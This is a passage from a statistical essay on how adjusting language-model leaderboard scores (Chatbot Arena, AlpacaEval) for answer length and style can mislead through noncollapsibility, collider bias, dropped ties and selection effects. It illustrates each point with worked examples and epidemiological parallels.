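The gap shrinks because the logistic curve flattens towards 0% and 100%. When two answers are equal in style, A's superiority raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73%, a gain of 23 percentage points. The same superiority adds less when style strongly favours one answer. It raises A's chance from 88% to 95% when style favours A, and from 12% to 27% when style favours the other answer. These two gains average 11 points.

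How much the gap shrinks depends on the strength of the omitted variable.

| Effect of style on log-odds | A's overall win rate | Gap without style in the regression | In rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 1.00 | 174 |
| +0.25 or −0.25 | 72.8% | 0.99 | 171 |
| +1 or −1 | 69.0% | 0.80 | 139 |
| +2 or −2 | 61.1% | 0.45 | 78 |

*Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) finds the same pattern in a similar case. According to *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022), the shrunken effect generally depends on the variable's whole distribution, not just its average. So if all developers adopted a similar style, the raw gaps between their models could widen even if nothing else about the models or voters changed.

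The second row of the table is close to Arena's published length coefficient of 0.249. At that strength, leaving length out shrinks gaps by less than 2%. Even if all four features always favoured the same answer, leaving them all out would shrink gaps by less than 3%. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) notes that noncollapsibility pulls an effect towards zero but never past it. The large moves of 2024 must therefore have come almost entirely from consistent differences in style between models.

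The problem becomes serious when the omitted variable is strong. Suppose style again adds or subtracts 2, but now favours A in three quarters of the comparisons. A wins 78.2% of the time, which corresponds to a raw gap of 222 points. The adjusted gap is still 174, so subtraction suggests that style accounts for 48 points of A's lead. But if style had favoured each model equally often, A would have won 61.1% of the time, a raw gap of 78 points. A's style advantage is therefore worth 143 points on the raw scale, about three times as much. The adjustment removed this advantage but also stretched the scale, which partly offset the reduction in the gap.

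Medical researchers often make the same mistake when they treat a variable as a confounder because adding it changes the estimated effect by more than 10%. In *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021) use simulations to show that this change can overstate or understate the confounding. They recommend comparing the unadjusted estimate with one from inverse probability weighting, which balances the groups without adding the variable to the outcome regression. For models A and B in the example, this means comparing 222 points with 78.

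Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, show how far apart the two kinds of estimate can be. In their example, a randomized treatment multiplies the odds of an outcome by 10 at every value of another variable, but by only about 1.6 in the population as a whole. Both numbers are correct, and they would differ however large the sample was. They add that the same problem affects comparisons between estimates that adjust for a mediator and estimates that don't, so it arises whether length is a confounder or a mediator.

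Their remedy is to convert the adjusted result back to an average, much as AlpacaEval does. For Arena, this would mean averaging A's predicted chances of winning over a chosen mix of styles. In the last example, the average is 78.2% with the actual mix, the same as the raw win rate, and 61.1% with a balanced mix. Both figures are on the same scale, so the difference of 17 percentage points is a meaningful measure of what A gained from its style.

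The choice of style mix still affects the win probability. If every pair of answers had identical style, A would win 73.1% of the time, because a difference in style would never outweigh A's superiority. Raw and adjusted rating points are on different scales, but averaged win probabilities can be compared directly as long as the analyst states the mix of styles used for each.

### Position and a judge's apparent sensitivity

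Style effects on Arena are fairly weak, but some language-model judges have an overwhelming preference for whichever response comes first. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, studied what happens when a regression ignores it. They use an extension of the Bradley-Terry model for rankings that combine several judges:

P(judge prefers A) = logistic(sensitivity × (score A − score B) + position effect)

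Sensitivity measures how strongly a judge responds to differences in quality. Evaluators often take low sensitivity as a sign that a judge is unreliable, and may give that judge less weight or drop it.

Let D be the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good responses minus the probability that it picks the second. Liu and colleagues proved that, for responses close in quality, leaving out position multiplies the judge's apparent sensitivity by about 1 − D². A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so its sensitivity appears to be about 36% of the true value.

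Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts does not solve this. Suppose A is better by 0.1 on this judge's log-odds scale. The judge prefers A 90.9% of the time when A comes first and 10.9% when A comes second. The average is 50.9%, which corresponds to a log-odds of 0.036. Averaging removes the advantage of coming first, but it also makes A's superiority look about a third of its real size, because of the same noncollapsibility that arises with style.

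Liu and colleagues tested the formula on 18 judges. They used 594 questions to estimate each judge's position effect and the models' scores. They then used 198 other questions to estimate each judge's sensitivity, with and without position in the regression. They excluded three judges whose sensitivity was zero in at least one version. Sensitivity rose for 14 of the remaining 15 when the regression included position. For Llama 4 Scout, it rose from 0.36 to 0.67. The shrinkage closely matched 1 − D², with a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios.

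The match is weaker evidence than it looks because both versions of a judge's sensitivity are calculated from the same verdicts. If each pair appears in both orders and the responses are close in quality, the ratio of the two sensitivities must be roughly 1 − D², whatever position effect the analyst enters. The test therefore confirms that the approximation works for the quality differences found in real data, but it can't establish that the adjusted sensitivity is the true one.

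Predictions of verdicts on new data provide better evidence. Including position reduced the prediction error by 14% to 23% across four datasets. On three of them, it also changed which judges looked worst. On one, Mixtral 8x7B rose from 19th to 15th of 20 judges by sensitivity, so a rule that drops the bottom three would no longer exclude it. On MT-Bench, the regression ranked an early Claude model first when it omitted position. Including position put GPT-4 first, in agreement with human votes.

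Liu and colleagues also gave each judge its own length coefficient. This lets judges differ in how much they favor long answers, but assumes that each judge treats length the same way for every model. Adding length alone reduced prediction error by 1% or less on all four datasets, so for these judges the order of the responses mattered far more than their length.

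## What an adjusted score estimates

Whether it makes sense to adjust for length depends on length's causal role, and in most evaluations, how the comparisons are produced determines that role.

### Random assignment makes length a mediator

Arena picks models at random and AlpacaEval gives them all the same instructions, so neither the prompt nor the voter influences which model answers. In *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins call the resulting property exchangeability, which here means that if one model's prompts had gone to another, the second model would have won as often on them, on average, as it did on its own.

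The effect of the model on the vote is therefore unconfounded. The difference between two models' raw win rates against the same opponents is an unbiased estimate of the total effect of swapping one model for the other, at least for those prompts and voters.

The software picks the model before the answer exists, so the answer's length can't affect that choice. Length is therefore a mediator between the model and the vote, not a common cause of both, and the total effect needs no correction for it. On sites where users choose the models, a taste for long answers could be a confounder, since it may affect both which model a user picks and how the user votes, but the length of the answer itself would still be a mediator.

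The votes come from an experiment that randomizes models but not length, so the data on length are observational and the relation between length and the vote can be confounded. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give an example with medical experts. Experts tend to ask about niche topics, which draw complex answers full of jargon, and they also tend to prefer detailed answers. An analyst who doesn't know which voters are experts could overestimate how much everyone else likes detail.

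### Three effects of swapping models

In an invented example, a company uses one model and is considering a newer one. Both have answered the same prompts, and people have compared each answer with a fixed opponent's answer.

| Length compared with the opponent's answer | Current model: share of answers | Current model: win rate | New model: share of answers | New model: win rate | New model's advantage |
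|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 50% | 44% | 10% | 40% | −4 points |
| Similar | 30% | 54% | 30% | 55% | +1 point |
| Longer | 20% | 59% | 60% | 70% | +11 points |
| All | 100% | 50% | 100% | 62.5% | +12.5 points |

Assume for now that each model would keep these win rates if someone else set the length of its answers.

The total effect of switching to the new model is +12.5 points, the difference between the raw win rates. It includes whatever the new model gains by writing longer answers.

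A **controlled direct effect** is the effect of switching while answer length stays fixed. Dubois and colleagues based their method on the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's work on this quantity. The corresponding calculation is a prediction at equal length, which here gives +1 point. But each fixed length has its own controlled direct effect, which is −4 points for short answers and +11 for long ones.

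An **interventional direct effect** keeps the whole spread of lengths the same instead of fixing one value. Each of the new model's answers gets a length drawn at random from the lengths that the current model writes. The matching calculation is direct standardization, with the current model's lengths as the reference population:

0.5 × 40% + 0.3 × 55% + 0.2 × 70% = 50.5%

The current model wins 50%, so the effect is +0.5 points. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* defines the draw as depending on characteristics that precede the exposure. For language models, this means drawing lengths from responses to similar prompts. Otherwise, the answer to a question about the capital of France might be assigned the length of an essay.

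The two direct effects differ because the new model's advantage depends on length. If that advantage were +1 point at every length, both direct effects would be +1, regardless of the length the analyst fixed or the model whose lengths served as the reference. The total effect would still be larger, at +7 points, because the new model writes more long answers and long answers win more often.

Arena's shared length coefficient comes close to assuming such a constant advantage, because it makes the gap between two models' ratings the same at any fixed length difference. No single gap could describe the two models in the example. AlpacaEval's separate coefficients let the advantage vary, but the ranking of two models could reverse at a length other than the one for which it reports scores.

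*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* also describes a natural direct effect, which gives each individual the mediator value they would have had under the other exposure. Medical researchers can't observe this value, because the same person can't be both a smoker and a nonsmoker at once. An evaluator can get much closer by sending one prompt to both models. AlpacaEval's prediction in effect sets the length of each tested answer to the length of the baseline's answer to the same instruction, so holding the length difference at zero is the same as giving each answer its natural baseline length.

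In the invented example, the interventional direct effect leaves 12 of the 12.5 points unexplained. If the current model wrote as many long answers as the new one, it would win 56% of its comparisons instead of 50%, so length alone accounts for 6 of those 12 points. The other 6 arise only because the new model makes better use of the extra length than the current model would.

An analyst can count these 6 points as part of the direct effect or as part of the effect through length. Standardizing to the current model's lengths leaves them out of the direct effect, while standardizing to the new model's lengths includes them and gives a direct effect of +6.5 points. Both choices are valid, but "the effect of the model apart from length" is ambiguous unless the report names the reference lengths.

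### Conditions for a causal reading

A direct effect depends on how often a model would win if its answers had to be short. A regression or a table of strata shows how often it wins when its answers happen to be short. Interpreting that result as a direct effect therefore relies on the assumption that the model's win rate at each length would stay the same if someone else set the length.

For the two to agree, the analyst must have measured every common cause of length and the vote. Some of these are easy to adjust for because they precede the answer. If the new model writes at length on medical questions and is also unusually accurate on them, the analyst can compare lengths within each topic. But there could always be another common cause that nobody recorded. Hernán and Robins explain that to rule this out, the analyst would need the outcome under the exposure that didn't occur, such as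 the vote that a 600-word answer would have received at 300 words.

Common causes of length and votes that the model itself affects are a greater problem, because ordinary regression gives the wrong direct effect whether or not it adjusts for them. For example, a model that knows more about a subject can include more facts, which make its answer longer and also win votes. An analyst who leaves the number of facts out of the regression will attribute some of their appeal to length. Adding it means comparing answers with equally many facts, which removes much of the reason to prefer the better-informed model.

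There is a solution if someone has counted the facts. For each model, the analyst estimates the win rate for every combination of length and number of facts, and then averages over the number of facts that the model usually provides:

win rate of model m at length l = sum over k of (share of all m's answers with k facts) × (m's win rate with k facts at length l)

The shares come from all of the model's answers, not only those of length l, so swapping models can change how many facts the reader gets while length stays the same. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* notes that researchers introduced interventional effects partly because they can still be identified when the exposure affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, while natural effects cannot. But the analyst still has to measure the common cause, and neither AlpacaEval's regression nor Arena's includes anything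 like a count of facts.

The calculation also needs positivity for combinations of features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that complete answers usually need some elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare. This makes it hard to tell how much voters care about each quality.

They tested how much this kind of overlap matters with two other features, truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated artificial preferences in which truthfulness counted for a quarter of an answer's score and instruction-following for three quarters. They trained reward models on datasets in which the two features were correlated to different degrees. They tested the models on new pairs with the same correlation as in training, and on new pairs with a negative correlation.

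| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy barely fell on familiar data, but it fell by almost seven points on pairs where one feature tended to be high and the other low. An analyst who tested only on familiar data would have noticed little. The gap between the columns was already about five points when the features were uncorrelated in training, so some of it has another cause. The correlation is 0.63 in UltraFeedback, the full dataset from which the test data were drawn, so a problem of this size is realistic. Positivity formally held in all of these tests, but some combinations of features were too rare to learn much from, and a larger dataset would have helped.

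The regression's functional form can also be wrong. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expect the best summary to be more concise than the best piece of creative writing, so extra words could help a story and hurt a summary. A single length coefficient might then show no effect and leave comparisons of both stories and summaries unadjusted.

### Two hundred more words of what?

Even with perfect data on all of these variables, "the effect of length" may not refer to anything definite. Hernán and Robins require that the values being compared correspond to well-defined interventions, and that those interventions correspond to what happened in the data. *Versions of Treatment* (Lundberg, 2019) discusses a paper in which Hernán illustrates the point with the question "Does water kill?" People can drown in water or catch cholera from it, and they die without it. Hernán advises specifying the question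 further "until no meaningful vagueness remains". His question ends up being about water from the Broad Street pump, the source of an 1854 cholera outbreak in London.

Obesity is a more contested case. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, Hernán and Taubman argued that exercise and liposuction can affect mortality differently even if they lower body mass index equally. The effect of "a body mass index of 20" is then too vague to estimate.

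The same objection applies to an instruction to make an answer 200 words longer. A writer could pad every sentence, repeat the main point, explain a difficult step or add new facts. Suppose that 200 words of new facts raise an answer's chance of winning by 8 percentage points and 200 words of padding lower it by 2. If half of the long answers in the data owe their extra length to facts and half to padding, an analyst will estimate that 200 more words add 3 percentage points, although neither kind of edit has that effect. If developers then pad more, so that facts account for only a fifth of the long answers, the estimate falls to zero even though voters' preferences have not changed.

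Some epidemiologists think Hernán's requirement is too strict. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that it would rule out obesity, high blood pressure and high cholesterol as causes, leaving epidemiologists to study only interventions. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, argues that an effect can be well defined without reference to how the cause came about. It is the effect of the smallest change that sets the variable to a given value and leaves everything else alone. For example, the effect of tyre pressure on how bumpy a ride feels makes sense even though nobody can change the pressure without changing the tyre's volume, its temperature or the amount of air in it. Pearl adds that effects defined this way help people choose between practical measures. If obesity had no effect on anything a patient cared about, the patient could turn down every drug whose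 only benefit was to reduce it.

Pearl's argument works better for formatting than for length. An editor can remove the bold type from an answer without changing its words, which is very nearly the minimal change that Pearl describes. Length can't be changed this way, because an editor who adds 200 words has to choose particular words, and readers respond to what those words say. Readers may also react to an answer's size before reading it, and this reaction could have a well-defined effect, but a regression on token counts doesn't isolate it. Experiments that rewrite answers can come closer to isolating it, because the researcher chooses how to make the answers longer.

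*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) starts from the same difficulty. The effect of one exact text is well defined, but the same text rarely occurs twice, and its effect is rarely of interest. The paper gives the example of an instructor who wants to attract more students with a better course description. The instructor can make the description more direct or more concrete but can't turn a Bayesian statistics course into organic chemistry. The paper's method requires the user to specify which part of a text must stay the same, usually its content, and which part may change, usually its style. It then searches for influential features only in the part that may change.

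Anyone who adjusts for length has to separate content from style, even if they don't realize it. An extra worked example in a mathematics answer could count as either. If it is content, an adjustment for style shouldn't remove its effect, but a token count includes the example either way.

An analyst could instead estimate the combined effect of length and the features that come with it. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) develops a method for this. A chatbot's output is partly random, so it could have given the same user a different answer to the same prompt. The researcher records one such alternative and how likely it was relative to the answer the user saw, which allows each conversation to be treated as a small experiment. For length, the method would estimate the average effect of receiving the longer of the two answers,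 including the effects of whatever else tends to differ between that chatbot's longer and shorter answers.

In their linear example, the bundled effect equals the isolated effect plus the effects of the features that change along with the target feature. If 200 extra words typically bring two more facts, each fact adds 3 percentage points, and the words themselves subtract 1 point, then the isolated effect is −1 point and the bundled effect is +5. In their example, the two effects are equal when other features don't change with the target feature on average and the target feature's effect doesn't depend on the user's preferences.

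Athey and colleagues consider the bundled effect the relevant one for a company deciding whether to steer its chatbot towards a feature. If the feature is longer answers, that effect is the +5. Subtracting the bundled effect from leaderboard scores would also remove the credit for the facts. Subtracting the isolated effect would remove only the reaction to the words, which in this example would slightly raise the scores of verbose models. A regression that includes length but not facts will tend to estimate something closer to the bundled effect, even though the term "style control" suggests the isolated one.

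### Whether style belongs to quality

Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable mediator" and want evaluations to prioritize content over style. They also argue that people usually think of a benchmark as a test of models, not of models together with their prompts, so its results shouldn't depend much on whether a model is told to be brief or detailed. They question human votes too, because internet users may focus on surface features instead of qualities that are hard to check, such as factual accuracy.

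On the opposing view, a suitable length and layout are part of what makes an answer good. If someone asks for a bedtime story and gets three sentences, the answer is worse because it is too short. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar include length and style among the features that can influence how much a user values an answer. If the ideal level of conciseness depends on the task, choosing the right length is a skill, and a score that holds length fixed does not measure that skill. Their medical experts want detailed answers for professional reasons, so an analyst should not treat that preference as an error to correct.

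The two sides disagree partly about whether voters who prefer a longer answer would still prefer it after checking its claims and noticing the repetition. It is hard to call the preference a bias unless they would change their minds, in which case it is hard to call it anything else. Ordinary votes give no evidence either way, because each voter chooses once and rarely has a reason to check.

They also differ in what they credit a model for. A user who likes long answers can ask almost any model for them, so length alone is a poor reason to rank one model above another. In the company example, the equal-length comparison leaves out two gains of 6 points each. This argument applies to the 6 points that the current model could gain by writing more, provided that its answers would be as good when it wrote at length on request. It doesn't apply to the 6 points that come from the new model's better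 use of the extra length, because no instruction to the current model would supply them.

Another reason to adjust scores applies even if style has value. Dubois and colleagues warn that length may predict preferences well at first and then become less predictive once developers optimize for the benchmark. Even if longer answers are better today because they contain more, rewarding length gives developers a reason to add length without adding content. This is a concern for public leaderboards, but not for a company that privately compares three models before buying one, because nobody trained those models to win its test.

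The appropriate effect therefore depends on the decision.

| Decision | Effect | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Which model to use with its normal settings | Total effect | Raw win rates on the user's own mix of prompts |
| Which model to use where answers must have a certain length | Controlled direct effect at that length | Predicted or observed win rates at that length |
| Whether to replace a model while keeping the present spread of lengths | Interventional direct effect | Win rate standardized to the current model's lengths |
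| Whether a training method did more than make answers longer | Controlled direct effect at equal length | Length-controlled win rate |

The company in the example should switch if it will use the new model unmodified, since people prefer the new model's answers by a wide margin. If the answers must fit in short phone notifications, the company should keep its current model, which is 4 points better at that length. If the answers must keep their current mix of lengths, the half-point difference is too small to matter.

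A published adjusted score often won't apply to answers of the length a buyer needs. AlpacaEval's baseline answers average 2,049 characters, so the length-controlled win rate is little help in choosing a model for 200-character notifications. It would be better to ask the candidate models for answers of that length and compare them directly, because this requires no assumption about how well a model that usually writes long answers would write short ones.

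The raw win rate also omits some of the burden of long answers, even when the total effect is the right one to estimate. Voters on a free website don't pay for the extra tokens, and they spend a minute at most reading a long answer. A company that pays for every token, and whose employees will read thousands of these answers, may reasonably choose a model with a lower win rate.

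## How adjusting for length can create collider bias

Babies whose mothers smoke are more likely to die in infancy than other babies. But in the 1960s, the epidemiologist Jacob Yerushalmy found the opposite among babies of low birth weight. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* reports that the pattern reversed at about 3,000 grams. Later researchers found similar reversals when they compared twins with single babies, and older mothers with younger ones.

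*The Birth Weight "Paradox" Uncovered?* (Hernández-Díaz, Schisterman and Hernán, 2006) measured the effect in US births from 1991. Overall, babies of smokers died 1.55 times as often as babies of nonsmokers, but among babies of low birth weight, they died only 0.79 times as often.

Smoking can appear to protect small babies even if it doesn't, because low birth weight is a collider, with smoking as one cause and malnutrition and birth defects as others. Smoking is a likely reason for a smoker's baby to be small, whereas a non-smoker's baby must be small for another reason, which is often more dangerous. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes VanderWeele, who calls this "an unfair comparison".

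Birth weight is also a mediator, since smoking can harm a baby by making it smaller. Answer length can likewise be both a collider and a mediator, because it depends on the model's general tendencies and on how much content it can provide for a particular prompt.

### A wordy model and a terse one

Suppose two models answer the same prompts. Each gives a complete answer half the time, independently of the other. Voters care only about completeness, so they choose the complete answer when only one is complete and choose at random otherwise. Each model wins 50% of the comparisons.

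The models differ only in when they write at length:

- The wordy model writes a long answer whenever the answer is complete, and half the time when it isn't.
- The terse model writes a long answer half the time when the answer is complete, and never when it isn't.

The table shows what happens in 1,600 comparisons.

| Lengths | Comparisons | Only wordy model complete | Only terse model complete | Equally complete | Terse model's wins |
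|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both long | 300 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 200 (67%) |
| Both short | 300 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 200 (67%) |
| Only wordy model long | 900 | 400 | 100 | 400 | 300 (33%) |
| Only terse model long | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 (100%) |
| All | 1,600 | 400 | 400 | 800 | 800 (50%) |

In every 100 prompts, the wordy model writes 75 long answers, of which 50 are complete. The terse model writes 25 long answers, all complete. When both answers are long, the terse model's is always complete and the wordy model's is complete two thirds of the time. Of every 300 such comparisons, the terse model wins the 100 in which the wordy model's answer is incomplete and half of the other 200, for a total of 200 wins.

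When both answers are short, the wordy model's answer is always incomplete. The terse model writes 75 short answers per 100 prompts, and a third of them (25) are complete. It wins the 100 comparisons in which its answer is complete and half of the other 200, so it again wins two thirds of the 300.

Someone who stratified by length would conclude that the terse model is clearly better at either length. But all 400 comparisons in which only the wordy model's answer is complete fall in the group where that answer is longer. The 400 in which only the terse model's answer is complete are spread evenly over the four groups. Comparing only answers of equal length therefore discards all of the wordy model's clear wins but only half of the terse model's.

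In a causal diagram, the relevant path is

model → length ← completeness → vote

Length is a collider on this path, so it blocks the path unless we condition on it. Conditioning on length opens the path, which associates the model with completeness and, through completeness, with the vote.

Regression has the same problem. A Bradley-Terry regression fitted to these 1,600 comparisons, with a term for which answer is longer, predicts that the terse model would win 69% of the time at equal length. That is a lead of 143 rating points, even though the two models are equally good. The regression also estimates a large benefit from length, even though the voters ignore length.

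Comparing each model with a fixed baseline instead doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the baseline's answers are complete half the time, regardless of length. Both models still win 50% overall, but the terse model wins 75% of the time when its answers are long and 42% when they are short, compared with 58% and 25% for the wordy model.

The total effect of swapping these two models is zero, and so is every direct effect, so the terse model's lead doesn't match any effect we might reasonably want to estimate. *Collider stratification bias II* (Banack, Mayeda and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about medical studies. An estimate with this bias doesn't describe a causal relationship in any population, including the one the researchers studied.

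On AlpacaEval, length control raised the scores of many models that wrote short answers. Collider bias would have this effect, but so would a correct adjustment for a judge that favors long answers, and the leaderboard can't show how much each contributed.

The bias requires both arrows into length. If a model adds the same 50-word disclaimer to every answer, those words are unrelated to completeness, and adjusting for them doesn't open a path. Models whose answers are similar in length are also fairly safe to compare. Ding and VanderWeele (2016) note in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* that collider bias is small when the exposure is only weakly associated with the mediator. But adjustment matters most for models whose answers differ a lot in length.

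### Adjusting for completeness as well

If someone has labelled each answer as complete or incomplete, the analyst can compare answers that are equally long and equally complete. There are 200 such comparisons between long answers and 200 between short ones, and each model wins half of them. Conditioning on completeness as well as length again closes the path from length through completeness to the vote.

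This simple fix works because the two models are equally complete overall. If one were complete more often, the analyst would need to repeat the earlier calculation with completeness in place of the number of facts. That calculation would lack data here, because the terse model never writes a long, incomplete answer.

Leaderboards don't have completeness labels, so an analyst would need a substitute, such as correctness. Mathematics questions often have known answers, and some coding arenas run the programs that models write. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, treats such feedback as partial ground truth. But a correct answer can still leave out the explanation the user wanted, and tasks such as writing a cover letter have no correct answer.

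Prompt difficulty is easier to obtain, and the model can't affect it. If hard prompts lead to long answers that often fail, adjusting for difficulty removes that common cause, but it can't account for differences between answers to equally hard prompts. In the invented example, adjusting for difficulty would not help, because the completeness of one model's answer is unrelated to the completeness of the other's.

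The difficulty term that Dubois and colleagues included in AlpacaEval's regression has the same limit. It accounts for how hard the baseline generally is to beat on each instruction, but not for cases where a particular model knew a lot about one topic, wrote more and won. The truncation attack exploited this gap by making each answer's length depend on how good the answer had been before it was cut.

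Adding a weak substitute can also give false reassurance. Preeclampsia raises the risk of both preterm birth and the baby's death. In *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?*, Loh and Ananth (2025) analysed 203,990 US births and estimated that preeclampsia multiplies the risk of death by 1.56 in total. But they estimated that its direct effect, which excludes the effect through preterm birth, multiplies the risk by 0.60, as if preeclampsia protected the baby.

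They then adjusted for three other complications that affect both preterm birth and death, including early separation of the placenta. The estimate moved only from 0.60 to 0.64. Loh and Ananth suspect that none of the three was a strong enough common cause, and a hidden one would have to affect mortality strongly to explain the result. Other researchers have suggested that stress matures the baby's lungs early, or that the studies miss pregnancies that end before 20 weeks. Similarly, a length-adjusted ranking could still have a large collider bias even if it barely changes when an analyst also adjusts for prompt difficulty.

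### Leaving comparisons out

Discarding data can also amount to conditioning on a collider if the models' answers influenced which comparisons remained. If they didn't, random assignment still makes the comparison fair for the remaining people and prompts.

For example, *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French arena's users as volunteers who tend to be interested in AI already, and who may type short prompts to test the models instead of doing real work. This limits how far the ranking applies to other people, but it doesn't favour one model over another among these users, provided the arena picks the models they see at random.

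*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2025) found that roughly 30% to 40% of the votes in three Arena datasets were ties. Many analysts drop them. For a single pair of models, this never changes which one is ahead, but it widens the gap. A model with 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties scores 60% if a tie counts as half a win, and 67% without the ties.

Dropping ties can change a ranking when tie rates differ. Suppose a second model has 63 wins, 37 losses and no ties against the same opponent. It scores 63% with or without ties, so it ranks above the first model when ties count and below it when they are dropped. Counting ties gives a score for all comparisons, while dropping them gives a score for only those in which the voter had a preference. An analyst who wants the score for all comparisons but drops ties will therefore rank the two models in the wrong order.

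Leaving draws out of a ranking also gives less weight to easy and objective prompts. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts from 3,000 votes for difficulty and subjectivity, and found that draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The lower weight is harmless if the models' relative strength is the same on all kinds of prompt. If it isn't, reweighting by prompt type can correct part of the problem.

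Researchers disagree about whether a tie indicates that two models are evenly matched. Tang and colleagues found that the gap between two models' ratings hardly affected how often they tied. Lee found that ties are concentrated in pairs with small margins. If so, dropping ties exaggerates the smallest differences most. Tang and colleagues measure closeness using ratings based on all of each model's votes, while Lee uses the head-to-head results between the two models.

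Dropping ties can greatly worsen the bias from adjusting for length. If voters in the wordy and terse example declared a tie instead of tossing a coin, the two models would still be even after ties were dropped, with 400 wins each. But the terse model would win every remaining comparison between answers of equal length, instead of two thirds.

Nobody can correct this later if the dataset contains only decisive votes. *BayesJudge* (2026) proves that such data are compatible with any share of ties below 100%. A leaderboard that drops ties should therefore at least publish how many there were for each pair.

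Most answers never receive a vote. In the data that Zilinskas and colleagues used, about 641,000 conversational turns produced about 208,000 reactions and 137,000 decisive votes. The ranking describes the frequent voters fairly if some people simply vote more often than others regardless of the answers, but it may not if the answers themselves prompt people to vote.

Suppose a model makes an obvious mistake in 10 of 100 comparisons and loses all 10. It wins 54 of the other 90, so people prefer it 54% of the time. Now suppose visitors always vote when they notice an obvious mistake but only half the time otherwise. The site records 10 losses from the mistakes and 27 wins in 45 other votes. The model's recorded win rate is 27 out of 55, or 49%, so it appears slightly worse than its opponent.

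A test of stereotyping shows how this kind of selection can mislead. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) compared two trained versions of a model on 8,139 ambiguous questions, which the model could decline to answer. The first version gave 1,397 stereotyped answers. The second eliminated 827 of these and added only 11 on questions that the first had declined. Yet stereotyped answers made up a larger share of the questions answered, because the second version answered a different set. Counting stereotyped answers as a share of all 8,139 questions avoids the problem.

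An arena's operators can't do the same, because they don't know how people would have voted in the conversations they left unrated. They do have those conversations, so they can check whether they differ in length or topic from the rated ones. They can then give more weight to votes from situations in which people seldom vote, but this corrects only for the reasons for not voting that the site has recorded.

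*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how Arena visitors may continue a conversation before voting. Zilinskas and colleagues compare style effects in single-turn and multi-turn conversations, which is useful for describing votes. Ranking models separately for each group is riskier, because the first answers affect whether the conversation continues.

People may continue a conversation because the task is hard or because an answer invites a follow-up question. If one model's answers often invite follow-ups, its long conversations will include many easy tasks, while other models' will mostly involve hard ones. Its win rate in long conversations could then look unusually high or low for reasons unrelated to how well it handles them. This bias doesn't arise if the answers don't affect whether people continue, or if the analyst counts only the messages before the compared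 models entered. Arena has that count for the votes it collects by turning direct chats into comparisons, because it draws the two models after the earlier messages.

Researchers sometimes group models by their ratings and then analyse the votes that produced those ratings. A model can get into the top group by being good or by being lucky, so the group's past results overstate its strength. The error is negligible when every model has very many votes, and analysing a new set of votes removes it. Bakshi and colleagues avoided part of the problem by predicting the result between two Llama models from each model's results against other opponents.

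Choosing which model to publish has the same effect. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) reports that Singh and colleagues found that some developers tested many variants privately on Arena and published only the best performer. If a developer tests ten equally good variants, each with a true win rate of 50% and 1,000 votes, the best will score about 52.4% on average, a lead of about 17 rating points from luck alone. Counting only votes cast after publication removes this lead.

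New votes don't solve every problem with grouping by score. If style and substance both raise a model's rating, then among models with equal ratings, those with more appealing style will tend to have less substance. A researcher who looks only at the top ten models could therefore find that heavier formatting goes with lower accuracy, even if the two are unrelated across all models.

Selecting pairs by their number of votes may cause a similar bias. Lee studied Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes and found that win rates differed from 50% by a median of 32 points. Lee attributes this to selection, because comparisons with a clear winner tend to attract more votes. Arena's early design favoured closely matched models, which should have had the opposite effect. Either way, these pairs are a poor guide to the typical gap between two models.

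### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

An analyst who can't measure completeness can still use what epidemiologists call sensitivity analysis to ask how strong its effects would have to be to overturn an adjusted ranking. In *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, Ding and VanderWeele (2015) derived a limit on how far a hidden common cause can distort a ratio of two risks. Their 2016 paper extends the limit to direct effects, where the hidden cause affects both the mediator and the outcome.

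Applied to win rates, the limit depends on two numbers:

- a is how many times as common the hidden feature is in one model's answers as in the other's, at the same length. This measures the association that conditioning on length creates.
- b is how many times as often an answer with the feature wins as one without it, for the same model and length.

The largest ratio of win rates that the hidden feature can produce by itself is

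bounding factor = (a × b) / (a + b − 1)

In the fixed-baseline version of the invented example, the terse model's long answers win 75% of the time and the wordy model's win 58.3%, a ratio of 1.29. All of the terse model's long answers are complete, compared with two thirds of the wordy model's, so a is 1.5. Complete answers win 75% of the time and incomplete ones 25%, so b is 3. The bounding factor is 4.5/3.5, also 1.29, so completeness can explain the terse model's whole lead.

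For a real case, take the length-controlled win rates of Claude 3 Opus (40.4%) and the Snorkel model (30.0%). Their ratio is 1.347. To explain all of it, a and b must both be greater than 1.347, and at least one of them must reach

1.347 + √(1.347 × 0.347) = 2.03

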